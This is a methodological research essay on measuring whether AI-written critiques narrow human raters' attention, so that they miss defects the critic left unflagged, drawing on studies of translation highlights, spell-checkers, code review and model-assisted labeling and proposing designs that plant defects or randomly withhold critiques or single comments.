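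The inserted errors were also glaring, so these checks probably overstate how much attention the translators paid to ordinary text. Zouhar and colleagues argue that the checks probably understate it, because the damaged segments were so unusual. But anyone who reads the translation at all will notice a run of random words, whereas a wrong number or a missing "not" can read well and show up only when the rater compares the translation with the source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The task was different, but this suggests that random words are far easier to spot than realistic mistakes.

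Another odd result is that damaging a segment raised the average number of errors raters marked by about 1.0 without highlights but by about 2.3 with them. The raters may have marked the damaged words in several pieces, or the AI may have highlighted more of the text around the damage, drawing their eyes to it. A study of narrowing would need to rule out the second explanation by showing identical highlights on the damaged and undamaged versions.

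### What a lack of additions means

In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the AI marked nothing in about 24% of segments, and translators left 88% of these unmarked as well. The researchers take this as confirmation that the AI missed few errors, and propose saving money by not showing such segments to people.

But narrowing would produce the same figure. Translators would leave 88% of these segments unmarked if 12% contained an error and they found every one, or if 24% contained an error and they found half. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how often comparable raters mark errors in the same segments without highlights.

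Translators added marks more often where the AI had already marked something, in 19% of segments with one AI highlight and 32% of those with three. This could mean that they searched less when the AI raised no concerns, or equally that bad translations contain more errors, including more that the AI misses. Some of the additions were also not new errors, because translators could move a highlight only by deleting it and creating another, which can only happen in a segment that already has one.

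The translators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. Zouhar and colleagues say this rules out a reliance on the AI that grows over time. That may be true, but only for a task in which about one segment in eight contained an obvious error that the AI had left unmarked.

### How planted omissions affect later trust

These obvious omissions led the translators to accept fewer of the AI's highlights. They accepted 84% in the document directly before an attention check and 73% in the document directly after one. Zouhar and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease in trust and take it as a sign that people are sensitive to the AI's mistakes.

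In an experiment on narrowing, this means the test interferes with what it measures. A rater who notices one planted omission may search more carefully afterward and catch the next one. The study would then measure less narrowing than occurs in ordinary work, where raters seldom see such clear proof that the critic has missed something. The translators may not have searched more, though, since they could have rejected more highlights without looking harder for unmarked errors.

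Other evidence suggests that such a loss of trust can last. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which people bet on an AI system's answers, and the number of confident mistakes it made early on varied. People who had seen no such mistakes bet 6.6 on average over the first 40 questions and 6.8 after that. People who had seen five bet 5.4 and then 5.3, with no sign of recovery. A single mistake had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

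The cleanest design gives each rater only one planted omission, after enough ordinary items to form a normal opinion of the critic. If raters have to see several, the experimenter can analyse the first one separately and check whether the narrowing effect shrinks with later ones. Subtle defects cause less trouble, because a rater who overlooks the defect doesn't learn that the critic missed it. However, the raters who do find it will be the more careful ones, and finding it will make them more careful still.

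### A spell-checker that misses errors

In *Does spell-checking software need a warning label?*, Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues (2005) planted errors that a spelling and grammar checker would miss. They asked 65 university students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake.

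Because Galletta and colleagues counted the three kinds separately, their results show both the benefit and the harm of the software. With the software on, students corrected more of the flagged errors, and those with low verbal test scores caught up with the high scorers. With it off, the high scorers did much better than the low scorers on the errors the software missed. With it on, the high scorers left about twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the low scorers. Galletta and colleagues concluded that the high scorers stopped looking for errors the software had missed.

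In this case, the critique could do the most harm to the raters who were best at finding errors unaided. A study that pools good and poor raters could therefore underestimate the harm to the good ones, who are the most useful for catching errors the critic misses.

Error totals would have misled here too, but in the opposite direction from the earlier examples. The Daily Northwestern's *pitt study fails ms word grammar spell checker* (2003) reported results for 33 undergraduates in Galletta's research. High scorers made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, and low scorers made 12.3 and 17. These totals seem to include errors that students introduced into correct text by following the software's advice, so they would greatly overstate narrowing.

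As in the prescribing experiment, dealing with the false flags may also have taken time that students would otherwise have spent searching. Galletta and colleagues don't say whether they randomly assigned students to the two groups.

### A colleague's comment on a program

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) ran a randomised experiment to test whether a correct review comment would help people find a second, similar bug and make them miss a different one. They asked 85 software developers to each review one of two short programs, which contained two planted bugs of one type and one of another. Some developers saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The others saw no comment.

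| Program | Remaining bug | Found with the comment | Found without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same type as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | +50 points |
| A | Different type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | −16 points |
| B | Same type as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | +13 points |
| B | Different type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | −5 points |

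Only the 50-point gain was statistically significant. The comment in program A was about a missing check that developers don't normally look for in a review, and it evidently reminded them to look for others. The comment in program B was about an ordinary logic error, which they would have been looking for anyway. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are helpful reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs.

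The reminder effect is well supported, and it shows why a critique in a planting experiment must not mention a defect of the same type as the planted one. The evidence that comments do not distract is much weaker. Recall on the different bug was lower with the comment in both programs. Combining the two differences gives a narrowing effect of about −10 points (95% confidence interval roughly −30 to +9). The result is therefore compatible with a slight benefit or with an effect as large as the −28.7 points in the prescribing experiment.

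Spadini and colleagues considered whether they had too few participants. They argued that with many more people and the same proportions, the effect would be statistically significant but trivial, because seeing the comment correlates so weakly with finding the bug. This is reasonable for program B. For program A, the correlation is about −0.18, which is conventionally small, but it corresponds to reviewers missing the bug in 33% of cases instead of 18%. A company that relies on code review would probably not consider that difference trivial.

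Spadini and colleagues may also have removed some of the narrowing when they excluded careless participants. They discarded unfinished and skimmed reviews, which left 85 of the 243 people who had opened the experiment. They judged effort partly by whether someone had entered a remark and spent more than five minutes. But a developer who sees the existing comment, assumes a colleague has already done the work, and leaves quickly without adding anything is an extreme case of narrowing. It would be safer to keep every randomly assigned participant and count such reviews as misses.

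### Why the results might differ

Galletta and colleagues found a clear loss on unflagged errors, as did Lyell and colleagues, but Spadini and colleagues did not. The difference may come from what people infer when an item isn't flagged. A spell-checker examines every word and a prescribing system checks every drug, so an item without a warning seems fine. A single comment from a colleague doesn't imply that the colleague checked everything else. An AI critique with several comments spread over an answer is probably closer to the spell-checker, particularly if raters know that the critic read the entire answer.

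The false warnings explain the difference just as well, because the spell-checker and the prescribing system both gave them, while the colleague's comment was correct.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving all assisted raters the same correct comments, but telling half that the critic had examined the whole program and half that it had examined only the first part. If recall on a defect planted in the second part is lower among raters told that the critic examined everything, they are taking the lack of a comment as a sign that the code is correct. The experimenter could then add a false comment to some of the critiques and measure how much further recall falls.

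### Recent studies that come close

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted omissions in AI critiques and compared raters who read those critiques with raters randomly assigned to have none. The nearest is *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether highlighting likely errors helps professional translators correct machine translations. It avoids two of the weaknesses of the earlier translation experiment. Sarti and colleagues ranked 24 translators by speed, then randomly assigned those in each speed group to one of three kinds of highlights or to none. They also inserted 13 errors that read much more naturally than random words, for instance by negating a statement or changing a number.

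However, Sarti and colleagues inserted these errors before producing the highlights, and all three kinds of highlights covered most of them. So these errors mainly show whether people correct what is highlighted. Removing the highlights from a random half of the inserted errors would have made the study a test of narrowing. They also had every translator finish with a set of documents without highlights, to measure how each normally works. A study of critiques could do the same to adjust for differences between raters, though working with highlights first may affect how people later work without them.

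*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which developers reviewed code, some of which was labelled as AI-written, that contained planted faults. The researchers told participants in advance that they would not measure whether anyone found the faults. An experiment on narrowing can't use that instruction, because people have less reason to search when they know their findings won't be counted.

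### From planted defects to natural ones

Even a well-run planting experiment measures narrowing only for the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and the reviewers together caught 93. The remaining seven were all deletions, where Litvak had removed information instead of adding something false.

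If critics tend to overlook missing information, many of the natural defects they leave unflagged will be omissions. An experiment that plants only wrong numbers and reversed conditions would provide little evidence about these. No line of text shows that a control group or safety check is missing, so the rater has to think of what should be there. A critique might make raters less likely to do that, but the effect may not be the same size as for a wrong number.

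Matching planted defects to natural ones by difficulty only partly solves this. An experimenter could choose planted defects that unaided raters find as often as natural ones, but two equally difficult defects can be difficult for different reasons. One may require a slow comparison with another part of the document, and the other specialist knowledge. If a critique makes people read faster, it will reduce recall of the first much more than of the second.

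Planting also separates the defect from the reason a critic would miss it. A critic may miss natural defects in long, confusing passages, which raters also tend to skip, or it may miss defects that are obvious to people. When the experimenter decides what the critique omits, neither pattern appears in the data. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Until someone finds out, researchers can't use a narrowing effect of −15 points on planted defects to estimate how many natural defects raters miss because of the critique.

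## Comparing recall on flagged and unflagged defects

An experimenter can run the critic normally and see which defects it misses, instead of choosing which ones to leave out of the critique. This works for both natural and planted defects. It also works on finished experiments if someone kept the critiques and the raters' reports.

### Splitting the list of defects

The experimenter needs a list of defects, a critique of each output, and reports from raters who worked with and without that critique.

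1. Someone reads the critique and marks every listed defect that it points out as flagged. The rest are unflagged.
2. Someone reads each rater's report and marks the defects that the rater found.
3. The experimenter calculates recall on the flagged defects and on the unflagged ones, separately for raters with and without the critique.

The narrowing effect is the difference between the two groups of raters on the unflagged defects.

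Matching comments to defects takes the most work. One comment can describe several defects, so counting comments isn't enough. Tufano and colleagues had two people independently read all 72 reviews in their experiment, and they disagreed about only three. But these readers knew exactly which issues the team had planted, and natural defects have less definite boundaries.

A vague comment, such as "the input handling needs work", might lead a rater to a missing check without mentioning it. If the experimenter counts that check as unflagged, the comparison will underestimate the narrowing. Suppose 5 of 40 unflagged defects have such hints, and assisted raters find 90% of those 5 but only 30% of the other 35. Their recall on all 40 is then 37.5%. If unaided raters find 50% of both groups, the narrowing effect appears to be −12.5 points, although it is −20 points for the defects without hints.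 It is safer to put the hinted defects in a separate category and leave them out of the main comparison.

Whoever matches the raters' reports shouldn't know which raters saw the critique. This is hard to arrange because assisted raters often keep the critic's wording. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, labelers edited only 15.3% of the comments they adopted from the model. Someone could paraphrase all the reports before matching, though this can change their meaning.

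### Why the comparison needs unaided raters

When a critic mostly catches easy defects, assisted raters will do worse on unflagged defects even without attention narrowing. Suppose a document has 50 easy defects, of which unaided raters find 80%, and 50 hard ones, of which they find 20%. The critic flags 40 of the easy defects and 10 of the hard ones. Assisted raters confirm 90% of the flagged defects and search for the rest exactly as well as they would alone.

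| Defects | Recall without critique | Recall with critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (40 easy, 10 hard) | 68% | 90% | +22 points |
| Unflagged (10 easy, 40 hard) | 32% | 32% | 0 |

Assisted raters' recall is 58 points higher on flagged defects than on unflagged ones, even though their attention has not narrowed. The gap is already 36 points among unaided raters, and the critique's help in finding flagged defects adds the other 22. The correct baseline for detecting narrowing is the unaided group's recall on the same unflagged defects, which is 32%.

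Even with an unaided group, an analyst might mistakenly subtract the change on flagged defects from the change on unflagged ones, which here gives −22 points. That figure measures how much more the critique helped with the defects it flagged, so it would be negative for any useful critique, even one that did no harm.

Critics probably miss different kinds of defects from the ones they catch, though the pattern seems to vary with the task. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers and found that the AI recovered most of the human comments, especially the severe ones, which would leave mostly minor defects for people to find. But in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Nguyen and colleagues found that AI reviewers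 wrote more of the comments on concrete technical problems in scientific papers, while human reviewers concentrated on higher-level judgments.

A very good critic may miss only defects so obscure that unaided raters rarely find them either, which leaves little recall for the critique to reduce. A small narrowing effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports unaided recall on the unflagged defects. An experimenter could separately analyse the unflagged defects that unaided raters find reasonably often, using one group of unaided raters to choose those defects and another to measure the effect. Using the same group for both would select defects on which those raters happened to do well, and so overstate the narrowing.

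### Running the critic several times

A language model may flag a defect in some runs but not in others, so experimenters can also compare recall of the same defect with and without a flag. Suppose a critic flags a rounding error in four runs out of ten. The experimenter randomly gives each assisted rater one of the ten critiques and gives other raters none. If 90% of raters report the error when their critique flags it, 35% when it does not and 50% when they have no critique, the narrowing effect for this defect is 35 − 50, or −15 points. The difficulty of the defect can't explain the result, because the defect is the same in all three groups.

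With several critiques per output, the baseline needs some care. There is no longer one fixed set of unflagged defects, so the experimenter has to weight each defect by how often the critic misses it. If m is the share of runs that miss a defect, a is recall among assisted raters whose critique missed it, and b is recall among unaided raters, then

narrowing effect = sum of m × (a − b) over all defects ÷ sum of m over all defects

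Suppose a program has two defects. The critic misses the easy one in 10% of runs, and unaided raters find it 80% of the time. The critic misses the hard one in 90% of runs, and unaided raters find it 20% of the time. If the critique doesn't affect how raters search, assisted raters will find 26% of the defects that their own critiques missed, because most of those are the hard one. The unweighted average for unaided raters is 50%, so comparing against it would show a 24-point loss that doesn't exist. Weighting each defect by how often the critic misses it gives a baseline of 26% and an effect of zero.

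The check doesn't work for defects that the critic always misses. These still belong in the main comparison with unaided raters, and the experimenter can see whether narrowing is about as strong for them as for defects the critic sometimes flags. If it is, the effect is less likely to be limited to defects at the edge of the critic's ability.

Critiques that omit a defect may differ in other ways from those that mention it. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, and that longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Critiques that omit the rounding error will therefore tend to be shorter, so their readers will have fewer comments to check and more time to search. This could make narrowing look milder than it would with a critique of ordinary length. Comparing critiques with the same number of comments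 helps, and deleting a comment at random removes the problem more directly.

### An experiment with 29 developers

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues has nearly everything this method requires. They planted 48 issues in 12 short programs, which were Java and Python versions of six projects. The issues included duplicated code, documentation that contradicted the program, and logic bugs. Most made the code harder to maintain and did not stop it from working. The researchers asked each developer to review three different programs, one in each of these conditions:

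- **Manual:** the developer had no critique.
- **ChatGPT:** the developer started from a review by GPT-4, a model several generations behind current ones, and could delete, edit or add comments.
- **Complete:** the developer started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told developers that it was automatic.

Developers completed 96 of the 120 assigned reviews. The researchers selected 72 of these, by 29 developers, so that each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs. The developers had 11.4 years of programming experience on average.

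| Result | Manual | ChatGPT | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the initial review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Initial issues that developers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines that the reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

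ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from those reviews reported 50%. If they kept every planted issue that ChatGPT flagged, they found only the other 8% of the planted issues themselves. ChatGPT had missed 58% of the issues, so on that assumption the developers' recall on unflagged issues was 8/58, or about 14%.

The 14% estimate rises if developers rejected some correct comments. Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues on average. At that rate, flagged issues account for about 37 points, and recall on unflagged issues is about 22%. The means in the table give a lower rate of 81% (7.1 out of 8.8), which would raise recall on unflagged issues to 28%. The two rates probably differ because the 89% is an average of each review's percentage, while the 81% comes from dividing the totals. But both rates include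 ChatGPT's trivial remarks as well as the planted issues it found. Developers with the complete review kept almost every comment about a planted issue, so 14% seems the most plausible of the three estimates.

The baseline for this 14% should be the share of the issues ChatGPT missed that manual reviewers found, which Tufano and colleagues don't report. The manual reviewers' 50% covers all the planted issues, including those ChatGPT caught, so subtracting it from the 14% would not give a valid narrowing effect of −36 points. The 14% is itself uncertain because it combines a mean (42%) with a median (50%). Each program had between one and seven planted issues, so a review could score only a few possible percentages, and the mean score could be well away from the median. If assisted developers found 60% of the planted issues on average, their recall on unflagged issues would be 31%, not 14%.

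Assisted developers and manual reviewers had similar total recall. If it was the same, any gain on flagged issues was offset by a loss on unflagged ones. Because ChatGPT flagged 42% of the issues, the loss would be 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, of the gain, so a 40-point gain on flagged issues would imply a narrowing effect of about −29 points. There would be no narrowing only if manual reviewers found as many of the flagged issues by themselves as assisted developers kept, which was probably more than 80%, while finding only about half of the issues overall. That is possible if ChatGPT flagged nearly all the easy issues and few of the hard ones, but some narrowing seems more likely.

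The reliability of this estimate depends on how similar the totals were, which 24 reviews per condition can't establish precisely. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted whether a developer would find each planted issue, allowing for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. The coefficient for ChatGPT's review was −0.004 (standard error 0.351), which means almost no change in the odds of finding an issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to twice the odds. If manual reviewers found 50% of the issues, assisted developers could have found between 33% and 66%. Combined with the same 40-point gain on flagged issues, those limits give narrowing effects of −58 and −1 points. The true interval is probably wider, because the regression has no term for differences between individual developers.

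The lines that developers commented on also suggest narrowing. Assisted developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments, so they presumably covered at least as many of the lines it flagged as manual reviewers did. Yet their reviews together covered 113 fewer distinct lines, so the missing lines must be ones ChatGPT hadn't flagged. Lines are a poor substitute for defects, however, because a developer can attach a comment to one line or to a whole function, and a few broad comments could account for much of the difference. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it.

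Results from the complete review, however, don't suggest narrowing. Because the review named all the planted issues, only issues that nobody had planted can reveal narrowing. Developers given this review kept 4.0 of its issues on average and finished with 9.6, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Manual reviewers reported 7.7 issues. The programs had four planted issues on average and the median reviewer found half, so about two of the 7.7 were probably planted and the other 5.7 were not. By this rough count, developers with a critique reported about as many unflagged issues as developers without one.

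Nobody checked these extra issues against a full list of defects, so 5.6 and 5.7 are counts of reported issues, not recall. The complete review was also less than half as long as the average ChatGPT review, which may have left developers more time and patience to search. The same calculation isn't possible for ChatGPT's reviews. Developers added about 4.7 issues to them, but ChatGPT also named some of the issues that manual reviewers reported.

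Issue counts can also hide differences in severity. Two experienced developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra ones from manual reviews 1.8, and the extra ones from ChatGPT 1.6. A longer final review was therefore not necessarily more useful. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing developers the automatic review only after they have finished their own.

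The data are public, including the 12 reviews that ChatGPT wrote, so someone could match those reviews to the 48 planted issues and calculate how many of the unflagged issues each group found. That would replace the estimates above with a measured narrowing effect, although the sample would still be small. ChatGPT's review of a Python stopwatch program flagged no issues, so all four issues planted in that program were unflagged.

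### Comments that replaced the labelers' own

Saunders and colleagues had labelers look for flaws in summaries that answered questions about passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Some summaries were by a model, some by a person writing honestly, and some by a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted labelers saw up to eight comments that a model had written and ranked by predicted helpfulness. They could adopt a comment with one click and then edit it. Six labelers worked on each question. For each of the three kinds of summary, one labeler saw the comments and one did not.

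With the comments, labelers found the hidden flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% without them. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points. The summaries' writers judged whether labelers had found the intended flaw and whether the other reported flaws were valid. They accepted about the same share of these other flaws in both groups (71% with the comments and 73% without), so the increase in reported flaws doesn't seem to come from labelers accepting worse comments.

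This is a clear gain in total recall, but it could have come with no narrowing or a great deal. To tell which, we need to know how often the model's comments named the intended flaw. Suppose labelers adopted 90% of the comments that did. If the comments named the flaw in 30% of summaries, adopted comments account for 27 of the 45 points. Labelers then found about 26% of the flaws that the comments didn't name, close to the 27% that unaided labelers found overall. If the comments named the flaw in 45% of summaries, labelers found only about 8% of the rest.

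Another result looks more like direct evidence that labelers searched less. Assisted labelers reported about 50% more flaws in total than unaided labelers, but the number of model comments they adopted was comparable to the total that unaided labelers wrote. So for every 100 flaws unaided labelers wrote, assisted labelers adopted about 100 model comments and wrote about 50 of their own, roughly half as many as unaided labelers.

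That could be attention narrowing, or it could be harmless substitution, in which labelers don't write down flaws that the model has already described. The answer depends on how many of the flaws that unaided labelers report also appear in the model's comments.

| Flaws | The model names half of what unaided labelers find | The model names a tenth of what unaided labelers find |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided labelers find, and the model also names | 50 | 10 |
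| Unaided labelers find, but the model doesn't name | 50 | 90 |
| Assisted labelers adopt from the model | 100 | 100 |
| Assisted labelers add themselves | 50 | 50 |
| Change in unflagged flaws found | 0 | −40 |

The published totals are the same in both columns. If the model flagged exactly half of the flaws labelers find alone, the labelers lost nothing by writing half as much, but if it flagged fewer, they missed flaws they would otherwise have found.

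There is some reason to expect a large overlap. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate comments by people from the same pool of labelers, so it probably learned to flag much of what they notice, which favours substitution. But the labelers had instructions to read only as much of the passage as they needed to write their comments, and someone with eight ready-made comments may decide they need to read very little. The labelers also had instructions to take enough time to cover every possible flaw at least 90% of the time, which should have discouraged them from stopping early.

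The timing data are also inconclusive. In an earlier test, labelers spent an average of 6.27 minutes and reported 0.74 flaws without comments, 5.82 minutes and 1.06 flaws with four comments, and 6.26 minutes and 1.31 flaws with eight. Labelers with eight comments had more to read in about the same time as those with none, which suggests that they searched less. But adopting a comment takes only a click, so they may have saved enough time on writing to search just as much.

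Saunders and colleagues released the data needed to distinguish between these explanations, including the comments that labelers saw, the ones they adopted or wrote, and the intended flaws. An analyst could compare how often labelers found the intended flaw with and without the comments, using only the misleading summaries in which no comment named that flaw. The assisted and unaided labelers would judge the same summaries, so differences in difficulty would not distort the result.

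The comparison would probably detect only a large effect. Judging by the published standard errors, there were about 80 to 100 misleading summaries, usually with one intended flaw each. If the comments missed the flaw in 55 of them, and unaided labelers found about 20% of those flaws, the margin of error on the narrowing effect would be around 15 percentage points either way. Including the other flaws that labelers reported would add data, but somebody would first have to list those flaws without relying on the labelers under study.

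### Teams of contractors and critics

McAleese and colleagues compared code critiques written by contractors alone, by a critic alone, and by contractors who started from the critic's comments. Contractors in the last group added comments less often than they kept or deleted the critic's. Their critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic's. They included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's did.

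Contractors may have stopped looking for bugs the critic had missed, which would explain why the teams did no better than the critic. But contractors also deleted comments, and if some of those were correct, the teams could have got the same result without any narrowing. Suppose the critic flags 70 of 100 serious bugs, and contractors working alone would find 10 of the other 30. A team that keeps every correct comment and searches as usual will report 80 bugs. If it wrongly deletes 10 correct comments, it will report 70, the same as the critic. The contractors may also have had little to add, because the critic caught more bugs than people did and they could already see its comments.

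To separate these cases, someone would have to count the correct comments that contractors deleted and the unflagged bugs they added to the critiques, then compare the added bugs with those unaided contractors found in the same code. The comprehensiveness ratings can't separate them. Other contractors compared several critiques of the same code and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it had missed any clear and severe problem. If a team added a moderate bug to its critique but still missed a severe one, its rating might not change.

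The figures for "flawless" answers, most of which were not about code, don't settle the question either. Reviewers with a critique downgraded 24% of the answers in which the critic claimed a problem, while unaided second raters downgraded 6% of the answers they rated. If the critic claimed a problem in a quarter of the "flawless" answers, the reviewers' downgrades would amount to 6% of all "flawless" answers, the same rate as the unaided raters'.

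The 24% also counts only problems that the critique pointed out, so it provides no evidence about narrowing. To measure narrowing, the researchers would have to sample "flawless" answers at random, including those in which the critic found no problems, and give critiques to only some of the reviewers. They would then count the serious problems each group found that the critiques did not mention.

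## Randomly withholding critiques or single comments

The most important figure for detecting attention narrowing is how many of the unflagged defects similar raters would have found without a critique. Finished experiments often lack this figure, but experimenters who plan ahead can measure it by randomly withholding critiques or comments. They can randomize by rater, by item or by single comment, and each choice measures something slightly different.

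| What chance decides | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rater ever sees critiques | The effect of working with critiques, including any habits that form | Raters differ a lot, so it takes many of them |
| Whether a rater sees the critique of a particular item | The effect of that critique on someone who gets critiques on other items | Habits may persist on items without a critique |
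| Whether a critique includes a particular comment | The effect of flagging one defect when the rest of the critique stays the same | It can't measure narrowing without a no-critique group |

### Withholding critiques from whole raters

If some raters never see a critique, habits formed with critiques can't affect their work. But any difference between them and the raters who do see critiques then partly reflects differences between the people in each group, which average out only with many raters.

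Sarti and colleagues used this design in their translation experiment. In each language, Italian and Dutch, three translators worked without highlights and nine worked with one of three kinds. One kind marked passages that other translators had agreed to change, one marked passages flagged by a trained error detector, and one marked words about which the translation model was uncertain. Because everyone corrected the same texts, Sarti and colleagues could compare translators who had seen a given set of highlights with those who had not, measuring how much each group edited inside and outside the highlighted text.

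| Language and text | Inside, highlights shown | Inside, no highlights shown | Outside, highlights shown | Outside, no highlights shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, biomedical | 18–26% | 5–8% | 5–11% | 2% |
| Italian, social media | 35–42% | 19–23% | 13–18% | 4–7% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 17–21% | 17–21% | 5–7% | 8–9% |
| Dutch, social media | 25–33% | 33–39% | 7–11% | 15–17% |

The figures are shares of characters edited, and each range covers the three kinds of highlight. In every comparison, Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the unhighlighted text less than those who didn't, as narrowing would predict, while Italian translators who saw highlights edited it more. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain some of this difference.

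A simpler explanation is that three people are too few to give a reliable comparison. The three Dutch translators without highlights edited about 4%, 14% and 29% of the social media text outside the highlighted passages. The first two average 9%, which is in the middle of the range for translators with highlights. The apparent narrowing therefore comes from one translator who edited heavily and who also accounts for the drop in the biomedical texts. An experimenter can't just discard that translator, but a result that depends on one person is weak evidence about the effect of highlights.

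The number of edits is also a poor measure of how many defects people find. Italian translators who saw automatic highlights edited more than twice as much as those who didn't. But when other translators marked the errors that remained in a sample of the corrected texts, they found an average of 99 with the trained detector's highlights, 119 with the uncertainty highlights, and 98 without highlights.

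The 13 errors that Sarti and colleagues inserted avoid this problem. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and between 60% and 63% with them. Much of that gain probably comes from highlighted errors, but the trained detector missed three of the 13 in both languages. Translators corrected 36% of those three on average with its highlights and 39% without any highlights. The estimated narrowing effect is therefore −3 points, but with three errors and six translators in each group, the true effect could be large in either direction.

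The correction rates for the three errors did not all change in the same direction. All the translators without highlights fixed an inserted addition, while only half of those with the detector's highlights did. For one corrupted acronym, the correction rate rose from 0% without highlights to 25% with them. The same segment contained a second corrupted acronym, which the detector had highlighted in Italian, and that highlight may have served as a reminder.

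The translators without highlights weren't entirely free of habits either. Before the main task, all 24 translators had practised on six documents with highlights.

### Withholding critiques on some items

An experimenter can learn more from each rater by giving them critiques on some items but not others. Differences between raters, such as how thorough they are, then largely cancel out.

The risk is carry-over, where working with critiques changes how raters treat items without them. Suppose raters who have never seen a critique find 50% of the unflagged defects, and raters with a critique find 35%. Raters who are used to critiques may still read less closely when one is missing, and find 43%. Comparing items with and without critiques then gives a narrowing effect of −8 points, although introducing critiques has lowered recall by 15 points. If the habit persists completely, raters find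 35% on both kinds of item and the comparison shows no narrowing.

Carry-over can also make narrowing look worse than it is, because an evaluator who suddenly has no help may search harder than one who never had any.

To measure carry-over, the experimenter can divide the items into two blocks and randomly assign raters to three groups. One group gets critiques only in the first block, another only in the second, and the third never gets them. Carry-over can't affect the comparison between raters with and without critiques in the first block. In the second block, the experimenter compares raters who had critiques in the first block with those who never had any.

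If the first of these groups finds 43% of the unflagged defects in the second block and the other finds 48%, carry-over has lowered detection by 5 percentage points. Without the third group, the experimenter would have only the 50% from the first block as a baseline and would wrongly attribute a two-point drop from fatigue to carry-over. The assignment of items to blocks also has to vary between raters, because otherwise one block may be harder than the other.

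Withholding critiques from randomly chosen single items gives a weaker test. The experimenter can check whether raters find fewer flaws in an unaided item when it follows several items with critiques. But this check would miss a habit that formed over weeks, because the habit would lower recall about equally on all the unaided items.

The study by Sarti and colleagues ended with eight documents without highlights, which would allow a rough test of carry-over in translation. If translators who had just lost their highlights left more errors in those documents than did the six who had worked without highlights in the main task, this would suggest carry-over, though the sample is again very small.

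### Deleting single comments

Randomly withholding single comments determines which raters see a natural defect flagged, so the defect's difficulty can't distort the comparison between raters. If a critique has six correct comments and one is withheld from each rater, every rater also sees the same number of comments.

Most of the difference between the two versions is the benefit of having the defect pointed out, so the difference does not measure the narrowing effect. The table shows three possible results of an experiment that also has a no-critique group.

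| Recall on the same defects | Critique narrows attention | Critique has no effect on other defects | Critique widens attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment shown | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Comment deleted | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| No critique | 55% | 40% | 30% |
| Benefit of the flag (shown − deleted) | +48 points | +48 points | +48 points |
| Narrowing effect (deleted − no critique) | −15 points | 0 | +10 points |

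Without the third row, the three cases look identical. The no-critique group can be smaller than the assisted group because each unaided rater provides a baseline for all six defects, while each assisted rater provides data on only one deleted comment.

Raters must not be able to tell that a comment was deleted. If the summary mentions six problems but the list has five, or if the numbering has a gap, raters would look for the missing problem. If two comments describe the same defect, the experimenter has to delete both or choose another defect. The remaining comments may also contain hints about the defect, as in an experiment with planted defects.

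No published experiment on AI critiques seems to have deleted single comments at random, but researchers have randomised the treatment of individual parts of an item. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* labelled certain segments of a program as AI-generated for some developers but not for others.

Deleting comments, like running the critic several times, can reveal narrowing only for defects the critic can find. Detecting narrowing for defects it always misses requires a separate comparison with unaided raters.

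### What to tell the raters

If withholding a critique leaves the comment space empty, raters may assume that the critic found nothing wrong and read less closely. This would lower unaided recall and make narrowing look smaller than it is. The interface should therefore distinguish "the critic found no problems" from "no critique is available for this item".

Telling raters that an item has no critique because of an experiment may lead them to treat it as a test. A reasonable compromise between this and saying nothing is to explain at the start that chance decides which items come with critiques. Raters then know why a critique is missing and have no reason to infer anything about the item from its absence.

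The experimenter can't tell raters which critiques have had a comment deleted, because raters would then search for the missing defect. The experimenter can tell all raters that critiques sometimes miss real defects, which is true of every critic. A strong warning would probably reduce attention narrowing, so the wording should match what raters are told in ordinary work. The experimenter can explain the deletions afterwards.

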